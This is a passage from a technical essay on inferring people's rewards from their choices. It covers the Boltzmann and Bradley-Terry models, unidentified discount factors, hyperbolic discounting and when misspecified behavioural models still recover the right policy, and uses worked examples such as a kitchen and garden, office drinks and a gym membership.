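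The ordering assumption fails here too, because the random terms for the two teas are almost identical, so they aren't independent. In reward learning, this makes the inferred reward depend on how an engineer lists the actions. If the kitchen had a second, identical door to the garden, the Boltzmann model would raise the woman's chance of leaving from 71% to 83%.

In *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, David Wise and Jerry Hausman (1978) called the independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations", while granting that logit's computational simplicity made it extremely attractive. Their alternative allows the random terms of similar options to be correlated. The analyst then has to estimate how strongly they are correlated, whereas logit assumes they are independent.

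Correlation between mistakes over time is a separate problem, and probably a worse one for reward inference. The Boltzmann model treats a person's mistakes as independent, so an error today doesn't make the same error more likely tomorrow. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is better. An analyst who uses the Boltzmann model and knows the walker's reward will still confidently predict route B on the fifth day. The error is more serious when the analyst has to infer the reward. If the walker takes A out of habit on 99 days in 100, an analyst who assumes β = 1 will infer that A is worth 4.6 more than B.

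Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. The reward was known, and the task was to predict each player's next action from everything that had happened so far. They compared several models in three kitchen layouts:

- The Boltzmann model, in a version that gives probabilities to whole sequences of actions and so leads to a maximum entropy policy.
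- An optimal policy, learned by a program playing with itself.
- An imitation model, trained on other recordings of people playing.
- Their own model, the Boltzmann policy distribution.

The Boltzmann and optimal models predicted no better than chance in any of the three layouts. The Boltzmann policy distribution assumes that a person first picks an entire policy, with probability proportional to exp(β × the policy's expected reward), and then sticks to it. When a player repeats a mistake, this model adapts and predicts the mistake again. It did nearly as well as the imitation model, although it used no human data beyond the episode in progress, which lasted less than three minutes.

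Laidlaw and Dragan conclude that if the Boltzmann model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't be used to infer the correct reward. That seems too strong, because in the simulations by Shah and colleagues, the method that predicted moves worst still inferred useful rewards. The Overcooked result still counts against the Boltzmann model, since the players were real people and the model failed in every layout.

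Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative, the Boltzmann policy distribution, is more credible, but it has a drawback that their experiments couldn't show, since the reward was known. It gives every policy some probability under every reward. Even unlimited observation of one person reveals only the one policy she picked, so it can't rule out any reward. Some rewards make her policy more likely than others do, but to infer her reward from this, the analyst needs prior probabilities for the rewards, or observations of many people who share the same reward. The ordinary Boltzmann model gives precise answers because it assumes that she errs independently in each choice, so that one person can supply unlimited evidence. Laidlaw and Dragan hope that their model will lead to better reward inference, but leave this to future work.

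### Comparisons used to train language models

Developers of large language models often train them on people's comparisons between pairs of responses. They fit a reward function to these comparisons and then train the language model to score well on it. The usual behavioural model is Bradley-Terry, in which the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

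where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the responses. This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β equal to 1.

The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two key assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry model, that preferences depend only on the difference in reward and that they are transitive, and says both are false in practice. Unlike the frequencies for the three drinks, comparisons can refute the model. If people prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 for each pair. The model then implies odds of 9 to 1 for A over C, so any frequency other than 90% contradicts it.

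The comparisons usually come from many people, which creates a further difficulty. Kallus interprets the random terms as differences between individuals around a shared average reward, so the noise includes disagreement as well as mistakes. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer response A and the rest find it appalling. If each person reliably picks the response they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher reward. This frequency measures how many people prefer A, and it can be read as a measure of how strongly they prefer it only under the assumption about noise.

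*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a more general model, in which the quality of a response has a probability distribution. The derivation requires specific assumptions about those distributions, so using Bradley-Terry in that setting means accepting them.

Kallus simulated what happens when the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong, using ten possible actions and 1,000 runs of 1,000 comparisons each. The simulation shifted half of the noise distribution up by an amount s and the other half down by s. With s = 0, the formula is correct, and a response that is better by 1 wins 98% of comparisons. With s = 1.5, that response wins only 56%, while a response that is better by 2 wins 94%. An analyst who kept using the s = 0 formula would infer gaps of 0.06 and 0.69 instead of 1 and 2, so a preference twice as strong would look more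 than eleven times as strong.

In the simulation, Direct Preference Optimization, a popular training method that assumes Bradley-Terry, did well at s = 0 and got worse as s grew. Kallus designed three methods that don't require knowing the noise distribution. The best achieved the highest average reward at every value of s. Another stayed roughly level as s changed but performed less well overall. The third, which kept a logistic formula in its training objective, was robust only to small errors.

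Kallus also ran a small test on a language model with 600 million parameters, using responses to 5,000 prompts, and found a similar pattern over four runs. Another model supplied the rewards and he added the noise himself, so no people took part. The test shows that the wrong formula can harm a language model's training, but it gives no evidence about how far real people depart from Bradley-Terry.

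*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026), which ranks language models by people's preferences, handles the problem differently. It takes the log odds for each pair of models and finds the scores whose differences come closest to them. These scores exist whether or not Bradley-Terry is true, because they are defined only in terms of the preference frequencies. They are credible as a summary, though they may not correspond to anything that people want. For example, if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 75% of the time, all three models get the same score, although people have a clear preference in every pair.

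## Assuming that discounting is known

In the kitchen and garden examples, the analyst knew that the woman weights a reward t steps away by γ^t and that γ is 0.9. In practice, somebody has to supply both facts. Suppose a man is indifferent between a good dinner tonight and a concert in ten weeks. If his discount factor is 0.9 a week, the concert is weighted by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so its reward must be 2.87 times the dinner's. If the analyst knows only that the factor lies between 0.8 and 0.99, the ratio could be anything from 1.11 to 9.31.

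This matters to a friend who can give him either the dinner or an even chance of hearing the same concert tonight. The chance of the concert is worth 1.43 dinners to him if his discount factor is 0.9 but only 0.55 if it is 0.99, so the friend should try for the ticket in the first case and cook dinner in the second.

### Why choices do not reveal the discount factor

Economists know this problem from dynamic discrete choice models, in which people repeatedly choose among a few actions that affect their later options. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, prove that any discount factor fits any choices in such a model if the analyst is free to pick the rewards. John Rust had stated in 1994 that these models are not identified. Magnac and Thesmar also credit Manski, who proved in 1993 that any model in which people care about the future predicts the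 same choices as some model in which they ignore it.

The kitchen and garden example shows why. With β equal to 1, the woman's choices imply that going inside is 1.9 worse than staying in the garden, and that waiting in the kitchen is 0.9 worse than leaving it. Suppose she loses 1.9 whenever she goes inside and 0.9 whenever she waits in the kitchen, and gets 0 otherwise. The best total she can get from either place is then 0, however much she cares about the future, because she can always go to the garden and stay there. A mistake lowers her best total only by the 1.9 or 0.9 she loses immediately. She would therefore behave the same way with a γ of 0.9, 0.5 or 0.

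Magnac and Thesmar also work out what an analyst must assume to recover the rewards. If the analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the random terms and the rewards of one reference action, exactly one set of rewards for the other actions fits the data. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) observe that, until recently, most results on recovering rewards took everything else in the model as known. In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord (2018) say that applied researchers usually fix the discount factor at a plausible value such as 0.95, and object that this often lacks economic justification.

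An unknown γ does less harm if the analyst needs the reward only in the environment where he learned it. He gets the gaps of 1.9 and 0.9 directly from the woman's choice frequencies, without using γ, so he knows the best action in each place. He needs γ only to compare policies that contain mistakes. Starting in the kitchen, the total losses are:

| γ | Never leaving the kitchen | Shuttling back and forth |
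|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 90.0 | 94.5 |

So shuttling is the better of these two bad policies if γ is below 0.9 and the worse if it is above. The best policy is the same in every row, but this depends on her discounting exponentially.

### Replacing a known discount factor with an exclusion restriction

An analyst can make an assumption about rewards and estimate γ from behaviour instead of assuming its value. Economists often use an exclusion restriction, the assumption that something changes a person's prospects without changing her current reward.

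Suppose the analyst believes that waiting in the kitchen, going out and going inside are all worth the same to the woman, and that staying in the garden is worth r more. If she waits in the kitchen for one more step, she reaches the garden a step later and loses γr. If she goes inside and comes straight back, she misses two steps in the garden and loses r + γr. The observed gaps are 0.9 and 1.9, so r is 1 and γ is 0.9. The analyst can find γ without knowing β, because the ratio of the gaps determines γ.

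The answer assumes that going inside is worth the same as waiting in the kitchen, and an error in these assumed rewards leads to an error in the discount factor γ. If she rather enjoys going inside, with a reward of 0.5, the same behaviour implies that γ is 0.6. If she slightly dislikes it, with a reward of −0.05, γ is 0.95. If the reward is −0.1 or lower, no γ below 1 fits.

Magnac and Thesmar's exclusion restriction gives a single discount factor whenever the future varies enough. It compares two plans. In one, the agent takes some action now and the reference action next, and in the other it takes the reference action both times, with the best possible choices afterwards in either case. The analyst must believe that the difference in value between these plans is the same in two states. Abbring and Daljord point out that this difference depends on expected future rewards as well as current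 ones, so it is hard to say when the restriction is believable. They prefer a restriction on current rewards alone.

One example comes from a study of prescription drug insurance for older Americans. Patients paid 25% of the cost of their drugs while their total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, then 100% until total spending reached $5,726. A patient who ignored the future would cut back only after passing $2,510, while one who looked ahead might cut back earlier if she was close to that limit late in the year. The analyst assumes that a drug is worth the same to her at two levels of spending below the limit, so any difference in her purchases comes from her concern about later bills.

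In another of their examples, drivers collect points when they buy petrol and exchange them for rewards. Drivers bought petrol more often as they got closer to a reward. We can learn about their discounting from this if the immediate benefit of a tank of petrol doesn't depend on how many points a driver has.

Both assumptions seem more credible than a discount factor of exactly 0.95, but they could be false. A patient who has already spent $2,400 on drugs may be sicker than she was when she had spent $1,000, and so get more benefit from the next prescription. This would hide some of her concern about the future.

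Even if the restriction is true, it may leave several discount factors possible. Abbring and Daljord prove that, under mild conditions, it narrows the possibilities to a finite number, apart from values very close to 1. In one of their numerical examples, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit. A person may respond little to future prospects because she cares little about them, even though they vary a lot, or because they vary little, even though she cares a great deal. How much they vary also depends on the discount factor, so the equation can have more than one solution. In some simpler problems, such as deciding when to stop doing something permanently, it has only one solution.

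An exclusion restriction has the advantage that data can refute it, whereas the unrestricted model can fit any choices. Using one still requires an assumption about noise. Abbring and Daljord assume that the distribution of the random terms is known. They report Norets and Tang's result that any discount factor from 0 up to 1 is possible if this distribution is almost unrestricted.

Magnac and Thesmar prove that a final date is not enough to identify both a person's rewards and how she discounts them. On the last day of a phone contract, for example, a customer has no later days of it to consider, so her choices show how much better one action is than another in the same situation. They don't show how much better it is to be in one situation than in another, and the analyst needs to know that to infer her discounting from her choice the day before.

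### A gym membership and a change of mind

So far we have assumed that the woman discounts exponentially, with an unknown γ. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) drop the exponential assumption and focus mainly on hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience.

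In their main example, someone first chooses between buying a gym membership and going home. If she buys it, she chooses between exercising and going home, and if she exercises, she enjoys the benefits one step later. The rewards are −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits and 0 for going home. She discounts hyperbolically with k equal to 1, so rewards zero, one and two steps away have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

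Before buying, she values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. Once she has bought the membership, exercise is immediate and its benefits are one step away. Exercising is now worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home, even though she has learned nothing new and her rewards haven't changed.

Her preference reverses because the weight of the benefits relative to the exercise falls from 2/3 to 1/2 as the exercise gets closer. With exponential discounting, this ratio is always γ, so the same plan looks best at both times. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

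It is therefore no longer clear what acting optimally means for her. Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent, which all behave alike under exponential discounting:

| Agent | How the agent chooses | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Makes the best plan at the start and sticks to it | Buys and exercises |
| Naive | Makes the best plan at each step, expecting to stick to it | Buys and goes home |
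| Sophisticated | Chooses the best action now, given what she will really do later | Goes home without buying |

Suppose an analyst sees a naive woman buy the membership and go home, and assumes that she is optimal and discounts exponentially. Let b be her reward for buying, and suppose the analyst knows that going home earns 0 whether or not she has bought a membership. Since she went home from the gym, the analyst infers that she found this at least as good as exercising. An exponential discounter would have known this before she paid, so buying would have been worth b + γ × 0 = b to her. She bought, so b must be at least 0. Whatever value of γ he assumes, the analyst has to conclude that she doesn't mind paying.

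With γ equal to 0.9 and a fee of −1, he could avoid this conclusion only if he valued going home from the gym at least 1.11 more than going home without a membership. That is hard to believe, since he takes the same bus either way.

Allowing for random mistakes makes the inference worse. Suppose the woman is naive and Boltzmann-rational with β equal to 1. Buying looks better to her than going home by 1, so she buys 73% of the time. At the gym, going home looks better than exercising by 1, so she goes home 73% of the time. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality with exponential discounting will infer a reward of +1 for buying, when her actual reward is −1. A program that optimised the inferred reward would buy her memberships she doesn't use.

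If she were sophisticated, she would buy only 27% of the time, and the same analyst would correctly infer a reward of −1 for the fee. The harm therefore depends on both how she discounts and whether she foresees her change of mind.

### Knowing exactly how she discounts

Perhaps the analyst only needs a better discount function. Skalse and Abate's Theorems 6 and 7 give some support to this idea. They apply to episodic environments, in which every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. (Hyperbolic weights shrink so slowly that a small reward repeated forever would have an infinite total.) Suppose the analyst knows the discount function, β and the transition probabilities:

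- By Theorem 6, the behaviour of a sophisticated Boltzmann-rational person determines her reward up to a version of potential shaping, in which the value of every action available in a state changes by the same amount.
- Theorem 7 is the corresponding result for a naive person, with values calculated as she would calculate them.

The simple formula for potential shaping no longer works, so the analyst has to calculate the permitted changes backwards from the end of the episode. Skalse and Abate do not determine the exact ambiguity for resolute people, because a resolute person's behaviour in a state can depend on when she reaches it.

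This ambiguity is harmless for predicting what she would do in the same environment. It matters to anyone who wants to use the reward with a different discount function, for example to work out what she would do if she were more patient. Suppose the analyst knows that the woman is naive and hyperbolic with k equal to 1. Two rewards that fit her behaviour are:

| Reward for buying | For exercising | For enjoying the benefits | Her behaviour | Best plan with γ = 0.9 |
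|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −16 | 30 | Buys 73% of the time, then goes home 73% of the time | Buy and exercise |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | The same | Buy and go home |

The rewards in the upper row describe someone who would benefit a great deal from exercise. Those in the lower row describe someone who likes buying gym memberships and gets nothing from exercise. A helper who wants to serve her more patient self couldn't tell which of them she is, even with unlimited observation, and so wouldn't know whether to take her to the gym.

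Theorems 8 and 9 generalise this. By Theorem 8, if two discount functions differ at any delay that matters for the number of states, then in some environment every true reward has another reward that gives the same behaviour under one function and different behaviour under the other. Theorem 9 applies to nearly every episodic environment, but only if the two functions give the next step a different weight relative to the present. For example, weights of 1/2 under hyperbolic discounting and 0.9 under exponential discounting meet this condition.

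Skalse and Abate conclude that inverse reinforcement learning alone cannot adequately reveal the preferences of people who discount non-exponentially. The theorems guarantee that a misleading alternative exists, but not that it is plausible. Someone who knows that people generally benefit from exercise could dismiss the rewards in the lower row, but that adds an assumption about rewards that doesn't come from the woman's choices.

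### Small errors and new environments

This problem remains even if the person discounts exponentially. Skalse and Abate (2024) ask what happens if the analyst's value of γ, or his belief about the transition probabilities, is slightly wrong. They also ask whether a correctly learned reward remains useful when γ or the transition probabilities change.

They measure the error with a STARC distance. To compare two rewards, they remove any differences due to potential shaping, redistribution or scale, and halve the distance that remains. The result lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 if the rewards rank all policies alike. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward will do nearly as well as possible under the other.

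Suppose the analyst has learned the woman's reward correctly, up to the usual ambiguity, and wants to use it with a different γ. In any environment where actions make a difference, the rewards that fit her behaviour can then be as far apart as this measure allows, however small the change in γ. If the analyst was wrong about γ when he inferred the reward, he cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, however small his mistake. Skalse and Abate consider 0.5 very large, since the true and inferred rewards are then nearly unrelated. Both results also hold for transition probabilities, and they apply to optimality, Boltzmann rationality and the maximum causal entropy model.

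It may seem impossible for such a small change to do so much damage. We can see how it happens by using a very large potential in the kitchen and garden example. With γ equal to 0.9, giving the garden a potential of 1,000 and the kitchen a potential of 0 turns the original reward into this one:

- Staying in the kitchen earns 0.
- Going out to the garden earns 900.
- Staying in the garden earns −99.
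- Going inside earns −1,000.

When γ is 0.9, going out and staying out is worth 900 − 99 × 9 = 9, the same as under the original reward. When γ is 0.91, the penalty for all the later steps in the garden grows from 891 to 1,001, so going out and staying out is worth −101. The best policy is now to stay in the kitchen, or to go inside if starting in the garden. Under the original reward, the garden is best at both values of γ. With a larger potential, an even smaller change in γ has the same effect.

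We can also use this reward to see what happens when the analyst is wrong about γ. If it is the woman's true reward and her γ is 0.91, she will mostly stay in the kitchen. An analyst who assumes her γ is 0.9 will infer a reward under which staying there is best at that γ. But under her true reward, going out is best when γ is 0.9.

For transition probabilities, suppose the garden door jams one time in a hundred. A reward of 10 when the door opens and −990 when it jams averages 0, so it fits her behaviour as well as a reward of 0 for both outcomes. If the door starts to jam two times in a hundred, the change hardly matters under the reward of 0, but under the first reward trying the door earns −10 on average, and she would do better to stay in.

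These examples use enormous rewards, and the theorems allow rewards of any size. If the analyst knows the scale of the woman's rewards and can credibly assume that every step earns between −10 and 10, the potentials of the kitchen and the garden can differ by at most about 10.5. That difference is far too small for a change in γ from 0.9 to 0.91 to make the kitchen better. A limit on the size of rewards is a much weaker assumption than an exact discount factor. It protects against small errors in γ, but larger errors would need a tighter limit.

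### Watching behaviour in two settings

The analyst could collect new data instead of adding assumptions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) uses the maximum causal entropy model to study what the analyst can learn from data with a second discount factor or a second set of transition probabilities.

A single setting leaves the same ambiguity as in the kitchen and garden, where the analyst could choose the value of each place. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves one number free for each state.

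Cao and colleagues then prove that observing two people with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities can identify that reward up to a constant, provided that their actions have sufficiently varied effects. The same thing happens with Boltzmann rationality in the kitchen and garden. Suppose the woman has a sister with the same reward and the same β, but a γ of 0.5. Three rewards that fit the woman equally well make different predictions about her sister:

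| Stay in kitchen | Go out | Stay in garden | Go inside | Woman leaves kitchen (γ = 0.9) | Sister leaves kitchen (γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 71% | 62% |
| 0 | 9 | 0 | −10 | 71% | 99% |
| −0.9 | 0 | 0 | −1.9 | 71% | 71% |

If the sister leaves the kitchen 62% of the time and stays in the garden 82% of the time, the only rewards that fit are those in the top row, or those rewards with the same constant added to each. The analyst may also find that no reward fits both sisters, which means one of his assumptions is false.

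This works only if he knows both discount factors. Suppose he wrongly believes that the sister's γ is 0.7. He will find a reward that fits both women's behaviour perfectly, but it makes being in the garden worth 2 more than being in the kitchen, when the true difference is 1. He can't use their behaviour to correct his mistake, because it determines only the product of this difference in value and the difference between the two discount factors.

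The discount factors must also be far enough apart. If the sister's γ were 0.89, her gap in the kitchen would differ from the woman's by only 0.01, and an error of 0.01 in estimating her gap could double the inferred difference in value or reduce it to zero. Cao and colleagues note more generally that statistical errors grow when the two settings are very similar.

It is hard to think of two people known to want exactly the same things and differ only in patience. Observing one person under different transition probabilities looks more practical. For example, the analyst could watch the woman before and after her garden door starts to jam. But Cao and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action and is the same in both settings, so trying the door must be worth the same to her on average however often it jams. If a jammed door annoys her, the average reward for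 trying it changes with how often it jams, and the theorem doesn't apply. The analyst must also believe that her wants have not changed in the meantime and that she knows how often the door jams.

These requirements are demanding, but much existing work makes a less credible assumption. Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum entropy methods tacitly treat the person as myopic, which in effect sets γ to 0.

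### How people discount

Evidence about people gives little support for fixing γ at a single number. Abbring and Daljord cite a 2002 review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, which found that estimated discount factors vary substantially between populations and between kinds of choice. An analyst therefore can't safely use a measurement of how someone discounts her savings to interpret her visits to the gym. Skalse and Abate observe that reinforcement learning researchers typically choose γ somewhat arbitrarily, so the number often has no empirical basis.

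The same review found that exponential discounting often does not fit the data. Skalse and Abate cite the review and experimental work from 1981 to 1997, all more than twenty years old, for their claim that hyperbolic discounting fits people better. They do not test this claim themselves, and they leave open whether people are closer to being resolute, naive or sophisticated.

Measuring discounting also requires an assumption about rewards. Suppose a man is indifferent between £100 now and £287 in ten weeks. If the value of money to him is proportional to the amount, his weekly discount factor is 0.9. If it grows with the square root of the amount, £287 is worth only 1.69 times as much to him as £100, and his discount factor is 0.95. An experimenter who wrongly assumes that value is proportional to the amount will therefore conclude that he is less patient than he is.

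Data on several delays can help distinguish exponential from hyperbolic discounting. If the value of money is proportional to the amount, an exponential discounter who is indifferent between £100 now and £287 in ten weeks will want £823 to wait twenty weeks. A hyperbolic discounter who is indifferent between the same two options will want £474.

Preference reversals count against exponential discounting, but they don't show that people discount hyperbolically, because any non-exponential discount function can produce them. One alternative is present bias, in which a person cuts every future reward by a fixed fraction in addition to discounting it exponentially. With a cut of one half and a γ of 0.9, the gym plan is worth 3.95 before buying, but exercising is worth −2.5 at the gym, so a naive person again buys and goes home. Present bias has two unknown parameters instead of one, and *Identifying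 Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that identifying both requires at least two exclusion restrictions.

The gym example allows a test of exponential discounting without a known γ or the Boltzmann formula. The test requires three assumptions: people choose better options more often than worse ones, nobody enjoys paying the fee, and going home is worth the same with or without a membership. Under these assumptions, an exponential discounter who goes home from the gym more than half the time must buy a membership less than half the time. The naive woman goes home 73% of the time and also buys a membership 73% of the time, so either she does not discount exponentially or at least one of the three assumptions is false.

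She may discount in some other way, or she may discount exponentially and have expected the exercise to be easier than it was. A friend who blames her discounting might offer to go to the gym with her, while one who thinks she misjudged the exercise might help her cancel the membership.

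## What a false behavioural assumption does to the inferred reward

Suppose the woman at the office values tea at 10, coffee at 1 and water at 0, but is often distracted, and so picks them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. An analyst who assumes that she is optimal and picks equally good drinks equally often finds that no reward fits, so he knows he has made a mistake. Two other analysts, one who assumes only that she is optimal and one who assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with β equal to 1, also rule out her true rewards. They get no warning, because their models fit the data perfectly and would keep fitting however long they watched. The Boltzmann analyst still correctly infers that tea is best and water worst, so a helper who relied on him would bring her tea. The analyst who assumes only optimality infers that all three drinks are equally good, so a helper who relied on him could bring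 her any of them.

### When no reward fits

An empty identified set shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. Take the woman who leaves the kitchen 71% of the time and stays in the garden 87% of the time. Suppose an analyst assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational and that her reward depends only on where she is. Her choice then affects only where she will be next, not the reward for her present place. The advantage of being in the garden next rather than the kitchen is the same from either place, so she should choose the garden equally often from both. She doesn't, so no reward fits. Her behaviour follows the Boltzmann model exactly. The false assumption is the one about her reward, which also depends on what she does, since she gets 1 for staying in the garden and nothing for leaving it.

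If the analyst allows any reward for any step, the Boltzmann model can never fail this test. Skalse and Abate point out that every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability is Boltzmann-rational under some reward.

Even when no reward fits the observed actions, the analyst may not find out. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) explains that many popular algorithms look for the reward that makes the observed actions most likely. Such an algorithm returns the reward that fits best, even if it fits badly. If the analyst assumes optimality with evenly split ties, his model can give all three drinks a nonzero probability only by giving each a probability of one third, so a maximum-likelihood program would return equal rewards for all three. Unless he also checked how well the model fitted, he would get the same wrong answer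 as the analyst who assumed optimality alone.

### A definition of robustness

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define what it takes for a false model to be harmless. Let f be the model that the analyst assumes and g the one that produces the behaviour. The analyst first decides which differences between rewards matter, and calls two rewards equivalent if they differ only in other ways. The model f is then robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

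1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
2. Every policy that g can produce, f can produce too.
3. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
4. f and g are different.

Condition 1 is the main requirement. In it, R₂ is the person's true reward, g(R₂) is what she does, and R₁ is any reward the analyst might infer from her behaviour. The identified set may exclude the true reward, as long as every reward in the set is equivalent to it. The condition must hold for every reward a person might have, so giving the right answer for one woman's drinks is not enough for a model to qualify.

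Condition 2 rules out an empty identified set. Skalse and Abate include this condition because algorithms differ in how they handle behaviour that is impossible under their behavioural model.

Condition 3 requires the model to be good enough when it is true, which mostly follows from the other conditions. If R₁ and R₂ lead to the same policy under f, and some person with reward R₃ really behaves that way under g, then condition 1 makes both R₁ and R₂ equivalent to R₃, and so to each other. Condition 3 therefore adds a requirement only for policies that g never produces. Condition 4 says that the model is wrong.

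Skalse and Abate apply the definition with two standards of equivalence. Two rewards are equivalent under the looser standard if they have the same optimal policies, and under the stricter one if they rank all policies the same way.

### What the standard models tolerate

| Assumed model | Optimal policies come out right if | Ranking of all policies comes out right if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | The model is true | No guarantee, even if the model is true |
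| Boltzmann | The best actions are the most frequent in every state | The person is Boltzmann-rational with some β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | The person fits the model with some weight on entropy |

The optimality model tolerates no misspecification, even in the version where the person uses every optimal action. Suppose a person with reward R does not use exactly the optimal actions for R. By condition 2, her behaviour is optimal for some other reward R′, and the analyst infers R′. R and R′ then have different optimal actions, so condition 1 fails.

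For example, if the woman in the garden goes inside by mistake once in a thousand steps, an analyst who assumes she is optimal has to conclude that going inside is as good as staying. In practice he would probably dismiss that step as a slip. That would be sensible, but it would replace the assumption that she is optimal with the assumption that her usual action is best.

The Boltzmann model tolerates much more. The analyst infers the gaps in value between actions from the logarithms of their frequencies. The logarithm rises with frequency, so the actions with the highest inferred value in each state are the most frequent ones. If those are also the truly best actions, then the analyst has found the best actions in every state, which is the same as finding the optimal policies. It makes no difference why she makes her mistakes or whether their frequency follows an exponential. If in some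 state her most frequent action is not the best, the analyst gets that state wrong. (Condition 2 also requires that she take every action sometimes. Skalse and Abate expect that most sensible algorithms would treat an action she never takes as one she takes very rarely.)

Suppose she acts optimally except at one step in five, when she is distracted and chooses at random. With two actions in each place, she takes the better one 90% of the time in both the kitchen and the garden. An analyst who assumes she is Boltzmann-rational with β equal to 1 infers that a mistake loses 2.2 in value in either place. The true losses are 0.9 in the kitchen and 1.9 in the garden. He still finds the optimal policy, which is to go out and stay out.

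The inferred reward ranks the other policies incorrectly. For a person who starts in the kitchen, the true loss compared with the best policy is 9 for both never leaving and shuttling back and forth. The analyst calculates losses of 22 and 10.4, and so thinks shuttling is much better. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model guarantees a correct ranking of all policies only if the person is Boltzmann-rational with some β, which may vary with the reward. A wrong β doesn't change the ranking because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant.

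The maximum causal entropy model likewise gets the ranking right if the analyst is wrong only about the weight on entropy. For the optimal policies, it is less robust to errors than the Boltzmann model. In the kitchen and garden example, suppose a woman dislikes going through the door, so her best policy is to stay where she is. She is careless in the kitchen, where she stays 55% of the time, and careful in the garden, where she stays 99% of the time. Staying is her most frequent action in both places, so the Boltzmann analyst gets her optimal policy right.

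An analyst who uses the entropy model with a weight of 1 can fit her behaviour by giving each action a reward equal to the logarithm of its probability. The reward is then −0.60 for staying in the kitchen, −0.80 for going out and −0.01 for staying in the garden. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the total discounted reward is −6.0 for never leaving the kitchen and −0.9 for going out and staying out, so he concludes that she ought to go out. His model assumes she enjoys being unpredictable, so he mistakes her carelessness in the kitchen for a pleasure that makes up for being in a bad place.

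Skalse and Abate place the entropy model between the other two. All three models fail if the analyst assumes the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities.

### Whether this refutes the law

One could cite the Boltzmann result as an objection to Manski's law. A careful analyst will give the exponential formula almost no chance of being exactly true, but she can still be confident in the optimal policy she infers with it, provided she is confident that people mostly do what is best for them. Her conclusion is then far more credible than the strong assumption she used to reach it.

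A defender of the law can reply that the conclusion also follows from a weaker assumption, that the best actions are the most frequent. This assumption covers the Boltzmann model for every β, the distracted woman and many other people. Anyone who accepts it can read the optimal policy directly off the behaviour. The conclusion therefore gets its credibility from the weaker assumption, and the exponential formula adds none. This is consistent with the law, which does not imply that a conclusion is only as credible as the strongest assumption that implies it.

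I think this reply is right, and a lemma in the longer 2024 paper by Skalse and Abate supports it. If a false model f is robust to misspecification with the true model g, then an analyst who knew g could also have identified the reward up to equivalence. To see this, suppose two rewards lead to the same policy under g. By condition 2, some reward leads to that policy under f, and by condition 1 it is equivalent to both, so they are equivalent to each other. If behaviour leaves the reward ambiguous under the true model, then assuming a false one cannot reliably resolve the ambiguity.

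The reply would be worthless if it could defend any inference. For any false model, one can define a weaker assumption as "the person follows one of the models for which this inference comes out right". That assumption supports the conclusion by definition, but nobody can judge whether it is true without already knowing whether the inference is right. The theorem for the Boltzmann model avoids this problem by giving a description that one can compare with what people do. The entropy model is closer to the worthless case, because Skalse and Abate can say formally which misspecification leaves its optimal policies intact, but they find this hard to express as an intuitive property and don't state it as a theorem. An analyst who relies on the entropy model therefore can't easily say what she would have to believe about people.

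The assumption that the best actions are the most frequent seems very credible for drinks at the office. At the average company in the study of retirement savings, 64% of the older employees contributed enough to get the full match, so the majority did what was best if they wanted more money. But 87% of the contestants in the Monty Hall experiment made the worse choice. The assumption allows for any amount of carelessness, but it fails when most people make the same mistake.

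### Conclusions that need the gaps

The reply is less reassuring when a conclusion depends on how much better one option is than another. In the earlier example, the helper chooses between coffee and the faulty machine that gives tea or water. The Boltzmann analyst recommends coffee, but neither the ordering assumption nor the weaker assumption that the best drink is the one chosen most often settles the choice.

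A weaker assumption would support the recommendation if it guaranteed the whole ranking of policies. With a single choice that has no later effects, a policy is just a set of chances of getting each drink, so the ranking includes the comparison between coffee and the machine. By Skalse and Abate's theorem, the Boltzmann model guarantees this ranking only for people who are Boltzmann-rational with some β. The weaker assumption therefore still contains the exponential formula and is hardly more credible than the one it replaces.

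The advice to bring coffee requires a weaker assumption than the whole ranking does, because the advice still holds if the formula is slightly wrong. It only requires the formula to be nearly right, which is more credible than its being exactly right but still a strong assumption. This assumption is false for the distracted woman, for whom the machine is much better than coffee.

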